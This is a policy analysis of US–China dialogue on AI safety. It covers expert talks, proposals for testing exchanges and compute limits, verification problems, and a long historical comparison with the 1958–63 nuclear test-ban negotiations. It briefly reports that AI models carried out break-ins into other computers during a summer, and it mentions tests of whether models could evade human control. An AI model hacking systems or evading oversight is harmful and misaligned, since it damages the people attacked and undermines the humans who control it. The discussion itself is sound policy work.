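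AI companies have held private talks too. In 2023, a private mediation group arranged at least two meetings in Geneva between Chinese experts and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian developer. In September 2026, the month of the Washington summit, NPR described further unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese. That month, security experts from the two countries also proposed AI safeguards modelled on nuclear ones.

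### From private talks to public agreements

Experts often raised ideas before the governments took them up, though the timing alone doesn't show that the experts influenced them. Scientists in Venice asked for incident reporting between governments in September 2024, and two years later the governments announced an incident channel. The Shanghai statement called for assurances before deployment, and 16 months later Bessent was talking about testing before release. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had been discussing military AI and human control for five years before Lima.

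But the experts have proposed so many things that almost any official agreement would match one of them, so a match is weak evidence that the governments got the idea from the experts. The evidence would be stronger if officials had reused an unusual phrase, said where an idea came from, or brought in somebody who had worked on it.

By that standard, the case for the incident channel is weak. The Americans proposed the alert system, and its main advocate was the Treasury secretary, who had spent the summer reading the same widely followed news about AI agents breaking into other people's computers. The idea of a hotline was already familiar from the Cuban missile crisis. The think tanks' contribution was a set of detailed designs for such a channel, and the September texts adopted none of the details.

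The role of private contact in the agreement on human control over nuclear weapons is harder to judge. Human control was already American policy before the Lima meeting, so no expert had to bring the idea to Biden. In 2024 China endorsed it too, and private contact may have helped. Fu Ying took part in both the scientists' Beijing meeting and the Brookings series, as did Xue Lan, who chairs an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. Chinese officials could have learned from people like them that the American proposal was serious and not a trap. This explanation is plausible, but no public document confirms it, and Xi may simply have decided that the promise would require little of China.

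The clearest lack of progress is on terminology. Even after three joint reports defining terms, the two governments announced a dialogue that they call by different names, about incidents that neither has defined. Either the negotiators did not consult the glossaries or they preferred to stay vague, which is common when leaders want an announcement quickly.

The glossaries could still be useful, because whoever builds the channel will need a form with a Chinese and an English term for each kind of event. In early October, experts at a Brookings discussion were already proposing practical steps for the official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If the governments publish the form, it will be fairly easy to check whether its definitions came from the experts.

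## What should the talks cover, and why do critics doubt them?

Proposals for the US–China dialogue range from comparing ways to test AI models to jointly halting the development of more capable ones. Critics' objections are much stronger against the ambitious proposals, which would need concessions from both sides. The concession China most wants is access to American chips.

### From comparing tests to stopping

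In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) offer the most modest plan. They want government specialists to meet regularly and describe how they test models and reduce risks. The talks would cover a short list of risks: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Neither government's precautions would depend on the other agreeing to take them too. They model this on the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, because they think the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of that announcement, not the policy.

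Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" and expects each country to make the most important decisions internally. Talks would help each side improve its precautions. The United States could learn from China, whose regulators have spent four years building a system of mandatory registration and testing. American officials could also question Chinese assurances rather than take them on trust. If a Chinese official said that laboratories tested whether a model could evade human control, an American specialist could ask how the test worked. A detailed answer would show that somebody had thought about the problem, though it wouldn't prove that anyone had run the test.

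MacCarthy and Schonander report that the industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for more. He thinks the two sides could use the dialogue to manage crises and define red lines on hacking, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. Red lines require more of a government than an exchange does. A red line on model theft, for example, would mean Beijing had to stop something American officials accuse it of doing now. MacCarthy and Schonander think such commitments should wait until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

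For the Center for American Progress, loss of control comes first. Before the September summit, it proposed that American officials brief the Chinese on the Hugging Face break-in, take their questions, and then ask outright whether China would discuss slowing AI development. It hoped for five results:

- an emergency line
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat"
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
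- a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public
- a statement by the two presidents about loss of control

The summit produced the emergency line and a deadline for another exchange, but none of the rest.

Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, eventually wants an agreement that limits both countries. Before the May summit, his *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommended a narrow safety dialogue combined with "maximum pressure", meaning much tighter controls on chips. He estimates that this could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing, he argues, would then be frightened enough of American AI to accept limits on its own models in return for even modest limits on American ones.

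McGuire also writes that the hacking ability of AI models doubles every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead is a fourfold advantage and a 24-month lead is a 64-fold one. A gap that wide would worsen the commitment problem and might tempt Beijing to act before the gap opened. McGuire expects China to comply because it would fear being caught, but that doesn't explain why the United States would comply.

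The most ambitious plan would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to do this. They admit that the political will does not exist, and offer the plan as a goal that governments could approach in stages.

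### What Chinese experts ask for

Chinese specialists mostly favour a narrow agenda too. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises views they published around the May summit. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai sets three conditions: reciprocity, limited scope and openness.

Cai uses "reciprocity" to mean that both countries should share incident reports and testing methods. China would not agree to fit into a risk assessment system Washington designed alone. Bounded scope means focusing on serious dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, without using "AI security" as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Openness means giving other countries, especially developing ones, a say.

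Openness is the condition Washington is least likely to accept, given Trump's opposition to global AI rules. Chinese experts also differ on how much it matters. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective governance.

There is more agreement about where to start. Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, suggests beginning with misuse by non-state actors, which Bessent also named as his priority in May.

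China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a tougher set of conditions shortly before the September talks. It wanted the two sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and it wanted Washington to show that its rules bound American companies before asking China to restrict anything. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has largely met the second demand. Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for weeks and got OpenAI to limit the release of another, while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its review system.

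The first demand is harder to meet because the same model can be both a threat and a competitive advantage. Mythos can find a flaw in a bank's software, which the bank could fix or an attacker could exploit. Chinese officials would call this ability a security threat, and American officials would be reluctant to give it up.

### Chips for safety

"Chips for safety" is a bargain in which the United States would loosen its export controls on AI chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. Critics expect Beijing to use the dialogue as a pretext to complain about those controls, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. McGuire says the Chinese delegation did this in Geneva.

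Many supporters of talks also reject trading chips for safety work. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says Washington should refuse such a trade now, as it did in 2024. Sheehan argues that safety takes sustained effort, so a government that did the work only as a concession would do it badly. He says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want to talk only about chips. The trade would also be lopsided, because China could stop testing its models after receiving the chips, and the United States could not get the chips back.

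So far, the talks have not won China any visible relief from US controls, which the United States tightened three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. This doesn't show what Chinese officials asked for in private. The temptation to make a deal may grow, because the trade negotiators who run the AI dialogue are working under a tariff truce that expires on January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

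Americans also disagree about how useful the controls are. According to The Wire China, Sebastian Mallaby, like McGuire a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that they have failed and that the two countries should strike a safety agreement, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons. If he is right, the United States would lose little by loosening the controls, whereas if McGuire is right, it would give away its main advantage. The small gap between the two countries' models supports Mallaby, but McGuire has the better evidence on hardware. He estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. The controls may well have slowed China, but not enough to stop it from staying close, in which case they still have some value as a bargaining chip.

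Chinese officials have a similar suspicion. A September column in Jewish World Review says the challenge is to persuade them that AI safety is not another name for holding China back. McGuire's strategy would make that harder, since Washington would be trying to widen its lead while asking China to discuss safety. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore want a rule that would prevent China from using the talks to loosen export controls and the United States from using them to limit what Chinese models can do.

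### What a test can give away

A test for a dangerous skill can help someone build that skill. Suppose American officials gave their Chinese counterparts 500 hacking tasks and a program that scored each attempt. A Chinese laboratory could use them to find out how dangerous its model was, but it could also make the model better at hacking by training it on the tasks and rewarding each success.

Sheehan accepts that the line is thin and suggests weighing a technique's effect on safety against its effect on capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. If capability doubles every four months, as McGuire says of hacking, a 2% gain is worth about three and a half days of progress, which is small next to a large improvement in safety. But nobody can measure "25% safer", and the effects of a technique can be hard to foresee. Training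 models on human ratings, for example, began partly as safety research and later helped turn chatbots into successful products.

Singer would limit what officials share. They could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but would withhold the prompts they use to extract sensitive data and any specialist knowledge of biology. In the hacking example, the Americans could explain what kinds of task they set and how they score them, but keep the 500 tasks secret. Singer also wants AI companies to help decide what is safe to say, because they know best what a description would reveal.

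The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has already helped share a safeguard in this way. It worked with Anthropic on a filter that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, and other developers are learning the method through an industry group, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Developers can share this method without revealing how to build a nuclear weapon.

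The Center for American Progress favors publishing research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and control, even if China publishes nothing in return. Americans could benefit if the research made Chinese models safer, because those models are available to everyone. One evaluation found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Better refusals would stop some careless or unskilled users, but not a determined group that removed the safeguards.

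American secrecy is also an obstacle. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced hacking abilities. American officials therefore can't tell Chinese officials what threshold they use, although a shared definition of a dangerous model would have to start with that threshold.

### Promises that nobody can check

McGuire argues that an agreement limiting China's AI would be impossible to verify and that China would probably break it. This is a serious objection to red lines and slowdowns, and Scher and colleagues designed their halt around it. They would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

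| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would track AI chips. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take two years to reach the prohibited level, but only about a week to reach the level that requires approval. The chip rule would make a large secret training run very slow, but small ones could easily escape notice.

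Better algorithms let developers get more from the same number of operations, so models trained within the limit would become more capable each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they have no similar way to track research ideas. McGuire's "impossible" is thus too strong for large training runs but close to right for research.

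Verification also makes leaks more likely. At first, the plan would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, which could mean Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this puts sensitive information at risk and that a halt would give up the American lead. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could eventually reduce the need for visits, and a third party could do some of the checking.

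A deal between only the two countries would not last, even if it were perfectly verified. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. An ambitious agreement would therefore need other countries to take part, even if one rejects Cai's argument about fairness.

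### Talk in place of action

A dialogue can also let leaders look responsible while they do nothing. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes recent US–China engagement as mostly frustrating, but still favours building channels. Before the September talks, the United States suggested asking AI companies to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress considered this inadequate after a summer of break-ins by the same companies' models.

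Neither country appears to have waited for the talks before acting. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited by Jewish World Review, even though the official dialogue was frozen throughout that period. The increase suggests that Chinese interest in the subject does not depend on American diplomats, though publishing papers is not the same as taking precautions. Washington also began restricting its own companies' models before any session of the new dialogue had taken place.

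This supports Sheehan's view that national decisions matter most, but it also raises the question of what talks add. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing, says the talks show Washington where China is going with AI. On this view, even talk for its own sake is useful. Chu added that the United States would not want to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, or "how to exploit" them. That remark would give Chinese officials who read it a good reason to say less in the talks.

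### Open weights and access to American models

Open weights are a hard subject because a rule that looks equal would fall almost entirely on China. Suppose both governments banned the release of weights for any model above a certain level of hacking ability. The leading American companies would lose nothing, since they already keep their best weights private. Moonshot and DeepSeek would have to stop releasing the weights of such models, and releasing weights is how they win users around the world. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave open weights out of the talks, warning that Beijing would see such a ban as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies.

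Washington's position is awkward too. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan encouraged open models. In 2026, it reportedly considered acting against Chinese ones, but American technology companies objected and it took no action. Xi has praised openness but also said that AI must stay under human control, which some experts interpreted as a hint that China might restrict open models for security reasons. If China did so on its own, the two governments would not need a deal.

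The United States and China could still work together on making open models safer. MacCarthy and Schonander note that nobody knows how to stop users from removing a model's safeguards, and that both countries would gain from a solution. A fairer set of limits might combine a rule on releasing weights with a rule on how companies use powerful models internally, and the second rule would fall more heavily on American laboratories. But MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid this kind of bargain, in which each country gives something up in return for the other's restraint.

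Access to American models is even more sensitive. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it set up a programme to let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The Next Web reports that Chinese officials feared Mythos could become a weapon against them and resented being shut out.

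Chinese researchers argue that they can't properly assess the safety of a system they can't use. American officials hear that as a request for the technology itself, and Triolo calls access "politically radioactive" in Washington. Sharing the software flaws that the models find might be more realistic. Banks in both countries run much of the same software, so a company could report a flaw to the software's maker and protect Chinese customers without giving anyone in China access to Mythos. Even this would have limits, because intelligence agencies sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it.

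### Who would have to be in the room

Asia Society argues that bureaucracy could stall the talks even if both leaders wanted them to succeed. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test models are not the people who can decide what happens to them.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
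| Judging security threats | National Security Agency; national cyber director | State security and public security ministries; armed forces |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | Industry ministry; state planning commission |
| Diplomacy | State Department; Treasury | Foreign ministry; commerce ministry |
| Reaching the president | Bessent | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff; senior vice-premiers |

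CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models for the US government, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily and it can't block a release. It is also politically weak. In April, the White House removed its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. The National Security Agency has more power and plenty of technical skill, but Chinese officials would be unlikely to speak freely to an agency that spies on them.

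CAISI has no direct Chinese counterpart. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, though some of its members do. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its presence at talks awkward. China's internet regulator has real power, since developers must pass its security assessments before offering a chatbot to the public. The foreign ministry can speak for China abroad but can't give orders to the regulator, the security services or the armed forces.

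MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, because mismatched delegations contributed to the failure of the Geneva meeting. Bessent and He Lifeng are already senior enough. The most useful American additions would be CAISI and the Energy Department's nuclear specialists, who have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024. The most useful Chinese additions would be the internet regulator and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Asia Society suggests watching whether Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, takes part, as a sign of how China will approach the talks.

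Those specialists could start with biological and nuclear misuse. Asia Society thinks this may be easier to discuss than hacking, because the two governments hack each other but neither wants the knowledge needed for such misuse to spread. Even so, it expects a working arrangement to take at least one or two years.

### Exchange or negotiation

Both governments' September texts describe a dialogue to "exchange views", which commits neither side to any precaution. Experts disagree about whether the two countries should also negotiate limits.

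Self-interest may be enough to produce precautions that require little sacrifice. The June executive order asks American companies to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before release. The delay is a burden for companies, but a government has good reason to want the test whatever its rival does. It has less reason to slow down AI research if its rival won't. Bessent said America can't pause because China won't, which is an argument against pausing alone and leaves open what he would do if China agreed to pause too.

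Sheehan and the Center for American Progress therefore disagree less about China than about how much danger would remain after each country took the precautions that suited it. An exchange is enough if little danger would remain, but negotiation is needed if a lot would. Sheehan accepts that parallel action might not be enough.

Chinese conditions already sound more like the opening of a negotiation. CCTV wanted Washington to restrain American companies before asking for limits on Chinese ones, and Cai wants both sides to give as well as receive. American experts who would keep chips, open weights and access to models out of the talks have good reasons, but the two countries would have to trade these things. Excluding them protects a modest dialogue from collapse but limits how much either side can ask the other to give up.

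## What did third countries do in the nuclear test-ban talks?

Third countries helped keep the nuclear test-ban talks going and contributed some of the technical ideas, but the United States and the Soviet Union decided the outcome. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. Britain was one of the treaty's three original parties. It often pushed Washington to try again, but as a nuclear power and an American ally it was never a neutral broker. The eight countries from outside the two alliances that joined the talks in 1962 were closer to what people usually mean by a third party.

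### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Fallout created public pressure for a ban. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Fallout also made atmospheric tests easy to detect, because the debris drifted across borders and foreign laboratories could collect it. A deep underground test keeps its debris in the rock, so the only sign of it from a distance is seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce every day.

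*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (comprehensive test ban treaty) (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains how scientists in 1958 hoped to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground drops first at some stations. A clear drop at any station would therefore rule out an explosion. The method fails when the wave is too weak to read. An operator could also fake a drop by switching a few wires, so Western experts were unwilling to rely on stations run by the country they suspected.

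In July 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts to work out how to police a test ban. They had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, a small American test in Nevada the previous September. The US Atomic Energy Commission had first announced that instruments detected it no more than 400 kilometres away, then changed the figure to 3,700 after scientists protested.

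The delegations proposed very different networks of control posts, which are stations with instruments for detecting nuclear tests.

| Proposal | Control posts | What the network would do |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Hear atmospheric tests; existing earthquake stations would cover underground ones |
| American | About 650 | Identify 90% of underground events of one kiloton or more |
| British | 160 to 170, plus ten ships | Identify 90% of underground events of five kilotons or more |

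The conference recommended a network of posts based on the British plan. William Penney, who wrote the plan, had led Britain's bomb programme, so this compromise depended on knowledge that a neutral country would probably have lacked. The network would still leave about 10% of the larger events unexplained. The Soviets expected 20 of these a year and the Americans 100, and somebody would have to visit the sites to find out what had happened. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the experts' report was vague about who would work at the posts and how the controllers would decide whether to visit a site.

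### Three inspections or seven

Formal negotiations began that October. Much of the argument came down to how many inspections a year foreign teams could make on Soviet territory.

| Date | Western demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Early 1962 | 12 to 20 | None |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Better science helped bring the Western figure down. Jacobson and Stein report in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966) that the Americans had used records from 1932 and 1936 to estimate that the Soviet Union had about 600 shallow earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more each year. In 1962, newer data cut the estimate to 170, which meant far fewer false alarms to check.

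The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, seems to have offered three inspections because he thought Washington would accept them. That autumn, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told a Soviet scientist that the Americans would ask for fewer inspections if Moscow accepted them in principle. The chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had also discussed numbers with a Soviet diplomat. Dean later insisted that he had mentioned only eight to ten, but Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that Dean had said two to four. Khrushchev said he had persuaded his government to offer three and felt betrayed when the Americans asked for more.

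Britain had added to the confusion in 1959, when the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, visited Moscow and casually mentioned figures from twelve down to three to illustrate a point. In his *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16* (1963), Macmillan complained that Khrushchev had treated this as a British proposal ever since. An intermediary who mentions a number, even as an example, may find one side holding the other to it years later.

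Macmillan also tried to estimate how much the gap between three and seven inspections mattered. He assumed 25 unidentified events a year. If one of them was a secret test, inspectors choosing at random would pick it 28% of the time with seven inspections and 12% with three. A country developing a new weapon would probably need several tests. If four of the 25 events were secret tests, the chance of inspecting at least one would be 76% with seven inspections, 62% with five and 42% with three.

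These figures assume that inspectors who reached the right place would find proof. Swedish scientists doubted that inspectors would find radioactive debris there, and American scientists increasingly agreed. If inspectors found proof only half the time, the 76% for seven inspections would fall to 46%, and the 42% for three would fall to 23%. Seven inspections were clearly better than three, but with either number cheating would have been possible and risky.

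A compromise on the number of inspections might not have produced a treaty. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five, but the Soviets would not discuss how inspections would work until the West had accepted their number. Burr and Montford quote Khrushchev's memoirs, which suggest a deeper reason for Soviet resistance. Inspectors, he wrote, "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

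### Macmillan's pressure on Kennedy

Macmillan could press Kennedy to seek a test ban because the Americans needed Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific, for a new series of atmospheric tests in 1962. In a message that March, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Tosec 95 to Geneva, March 21*, Macmillan reminded Kennedy of their bargain. Britain would provide the island, and the two governments would try again to get a test ban before using it.

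Macmillan did not try to stop the tests. When Kennedy changed the plans at short notice, Macmillan replied "in for a penny in for a pound", according to a note to *Letter From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*. But he asked Kennedy to promise new test-ban proposals in the speech announcing the tests. He also suggested a joint appeal to Khrushchev and supplied a draft, as an Office of the Historian *Editorial Note* records. Britain was arguing for the Western position rather than a compromise between the two sides. The statement that Kennedy and Macmillan issued in April 1962 still demanded international verification inside the Soviet Union.

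Britain also had to ask to be included when American and Soviet officials arranged private talks on the test ban in January 1963. Macmillan made the request, and Kennedy agreed the same day that the allies should "stick together", according to another Office of the Historian *Editorial Note*. Those talks broke down within weeks over inspections.

Macmillan tried to restart the talks with a letter on March 16. He set out several options, including a summit of the three leaders and a personal emissary to Khrushchev, perhaps the veteran diplomat Averell Harriman or Robert Kennedy, the president's brother. He suggested settling on about five inspections and letting unused ones carry over to the next year. He also wanted to pair the ban with an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons, which he thought would appeal to the Soviets because they feared a German bomb.

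Kennedy was in less of a hurry than Macmillan. In *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, he replied that Khrushchev would probably have to wait before making another move, but Kennedy wanted to keep talking and liked the idea of a parallel agreement. The two men then exchanged drafts of a joint letter, which they sent to Khrushchev on April 15. On June 10, Kennedy announced that the three leaders had agreed to send senior negotiators to Moscow, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big 3 OK A-Ban Talks In Moscow; U.S. Sets Moratorium on Tests* (1963) reported.

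The Moscow talks opened on July 15, less than a month after the superpowers had agreed to set up their hotline. Harriman represented the United States, and Lord Hailsham, the science minister, represented Britain. The Soviets still refused inspections, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. They initialled it after ten days, and the three foreign ministers signed it on August 5.

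### Did Britain change the result?

Harold Evans, Macmillan's former spokesman and so not a neutral judge, later gave Macmillan most of the credit, for seeing the opportunity in Moscow and coaxing the Americans into taking it. The historian Nigel Ashton is more cautious, according to Ruane's review *Kennedy, Macmillan and the Cold War*. He thinks Macmillan was instrumental in reviving the talks in the spring of 1963, but calls the British part "special but subordinate". In Moscow, the superpowers led the negotiations and the British mostly watched. *Kennedy, Macmillan and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1961-63* (Oliver, 1997) gives Britain and the United States joint credit, finding that they kept a broad unity of purpose despite tensions over how to win the Cold War.

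Other pressures also favoured a treaty. Jacobson and Stein note that most analysts saw the Cuban missile crisis as an important reason for the change in Soviet policy, perhaps the most important. By the end of 1962, both superpowers were learning less from each atmospheric test. A treaty would also isolate China, which wanted its own bomb and was quarrelling with Khrushchev. In June 1963, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt.

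Britain probably had little effect on the treaty's terms. The West had formally offered a ban that did not cover underground tests in August 1962, and Khrushchev rejected it until late spring 1963. In his March letter to Kennedy, Macmillan was mainly trying to rescue the wider ban, with inspections, and he failed. He is more likely to have affected the timing, because Kennedy's reply shows that the president was prepared to wait.

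Although Britain changed only the timing, that may have been important. Macmillan resigned in October 1963, Kennedy was assassinated in November, and Khrushchev fell from power the following October. If the talks had slipped by six months, two of the three leaders would have been new, and by the end of 1964 all three would have been. Their successors might not have agreed.

### The eight-nation memorandum

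In March 1962, the negotiations moved to a new 18-member disarmament committee in Geneva. Five members belonged to NATO (France never attended) and five to the Soviet alliance. The other eight were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt's name at the time). The three nuclear powers negotiated in a subcommittee, while the other members read the records, asked questions and made suggestions in the full sessions.

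By April, the nuclear powers were deadlocked and the Americans were about to resume atmospheric tests. On April 16, the eight presented a joint memorandum, which the Ethiopian, Indian and Swedish delegates had drafted. The eight proposed building on the observation posts that countries already ran instead of creating a new international network. A commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would study the data and report any suspicious event. If the commission could not tell what had happened, the government concerned "could invite" it to visit the site.

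The memorandum did not make clear whether a government could refuse to invite inspectors. An earlier draft had come closer to requiring governments to accept inspections, but India's delegate, Arthur Lall, insisted on making the wording vaguer. The Soviets accepted the memorandum as a basis for talks three days later and read the visits as voluntary, while the Americans and British argued that it made them compulsory. The eight refused to say who was right, because they had reached their own compromise with difficulty and feared that a clear answer would align them with one side. The Americans suggested that some of the eight join the subcommittee, but the Soviets refused.

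The eight also failed to stop the testing. The United States resumed atmospheric tests ten days after receiving the memorandum, and the Soviet Union followed in August. The nuclear powers set off more explosions in 1962 than in any previous year.

Still, a delegate said in a United Nations debate that the memorandum had "certainly unfrozen the situation", and Western conduct partly supports that claim. The American delegation in Geneva advised Washington that any new proposal should be related to the memorandum "at least superficially", according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. Officials in Washington considered simply repeating their 1961 offer but rejected the idea, partly because it would seem to ignore the eight.

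The result was a new Western draft treaty, dated August 27, 1962, which relied largely on stations that each country would run itself. It would probably have given non-aligned states seven of the 15 seats on the supervising commission, up from three of 11 in the previous Western draft. The eight had changed how the West proposed to verify a ban, but governments, not independent scientists, would hold the seats, and the West kept its main condition that inspections be compulsory.

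The eight countries had more effect on the partial ban, the idea that eventually succeeded. In March 1962, Brazil's foreign minister argued that countries should stop atmospheric and underwater tests at once, because everyone could already detect them. Brazil repeated the point in July, and by early August all eight supported some kind of partial ban. American officials had drafted one but were keeping it in reserve. Jacobson and Stein attribute the decision to present it on August 27, alongside the full ban, to the support of the eight and the cold Soviet response to what the West was planning.

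Washington had first raised a partial ban in 1959, before Brazil did, but the eight made it safer to propose. American officials had worried that the eight would take a partial ban as a sign that Washington had ignored their efforts to find a compromise on a full one. The officials had much less reason to worry once the eight were asking for a partial ban themselves.

Canada played a similar role, though it belonged to NATO. It sided with the eight so often that delegates jokingly called it the ninth non-aligned country.

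### Sweden's seismologists

Sweden was the only one of the eight to keep technical advisers in its delegation throughout, and it could also call on the seismological station at Uppsala University. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter 2019) describes how Sweden's leaders had planned to acquire nuclear weapons before the country became a leader of the disarmament movement. Swedish experts therefore understood nuclear weapons as well as seismology.

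On August 1, 1962, Swedish delegate Alva Myrdal presented evidence that the world already had much of a monitoring network. Using public sources, her delegation had counted about 800 seismological stations around the world and 7,800 weather stations on land, many of which could monitor tests at modest extra cost. She also pointed out that 65 countries had sent reports of a French underground test that May to an American government agency within six weeks. Czechoslovakia and East Germany were among the fastest, so communist countries were already sharing data with Washington.

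She also wanted to use existing stations because good scientists would soon lose interest in a job of only waiting for somebody to cheat, but would happily report suspicious signals while doing their own research.

Sweden had experts whom the Americans could try to convince. In the spring of 1962, Washington sent Wiesner and other scientists to Geneva to explain the detection problem to the eight nonaligned delegations. On April 2, the Swedish delegate said he knew of no real disagreement between American and Swedish scientists about detecting and identifying seismic events. Because Sweden was neutral, his statement carried more weight than another American speech. But secrets were not safe in Sweden just because it was neutral. In June 1963, Swedish police arrested Stig Wennerström, a colonel who worked on disarmament in Stockholm, for spying for the Soviet Union.

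The nuclear powers never set up the scientific commission that Sweden wanted, but the Swedes kept working on detection. In 1969, Myrdal, by then the disarmament minister, opened a seismic station at Hagfors, a site chosen for its solid granite and distance from industrial noise. The station now serves the monitoring network for a comprehensive ban, according to Olsson's *Upgrade of the Swedish auxiliary seismic array AS101 in Hagfors*. Also in 1969, the Stockholm research institute SIPRI published *Seismic Methods for Monitoring Underground Explosions*, an assessment by seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers.

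### The Pugwash scientists

The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from East and West as private individuals, in what are now called Track 2 talks. At a London meeting in September 1962, three Americans and three Soviets proposed placing sealed, automatic seismic recorders on each country's territory. The host could not easily tamper with these "black boxes", and foreigners would not need to live beside them. The six scientists thought the data would leave very few events needing an inspection.

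Moscow took up the idea in December. It offered three sites and agreed that foreigners could help deliver and replace the boxes, its first offer in a year to admit any foreigners for test-ban work. By the end of January 1963, the two sides had agreed on three sites in each country, but the Americans wanted at least seven in the Soviet Union and would not accept the boxes as a substitute for inspections. Kennedy pointed out to Khrushchev that none of the three American signatories was a seismologist or spoke for the government.

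Private contacts also made it easier for the two sides to misread each other. At the London meeting, some American scientists told Soviet colleagues that the West would be satisfied with very few inspections. The Soviet scientist Wiesner spoke to a few weeks later was a friend from earlier Pugwash meetings. Both conversations may have encouraged Khrushchev to think that three inspections would be enough. Private experts can suggest ideas that officials can't, but the other side may mistake their hopes for an offer. A written note saying which statements had official backing might have spared Khrushchev his embarrassment in front of his ministers.

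### Leaving out underground tests

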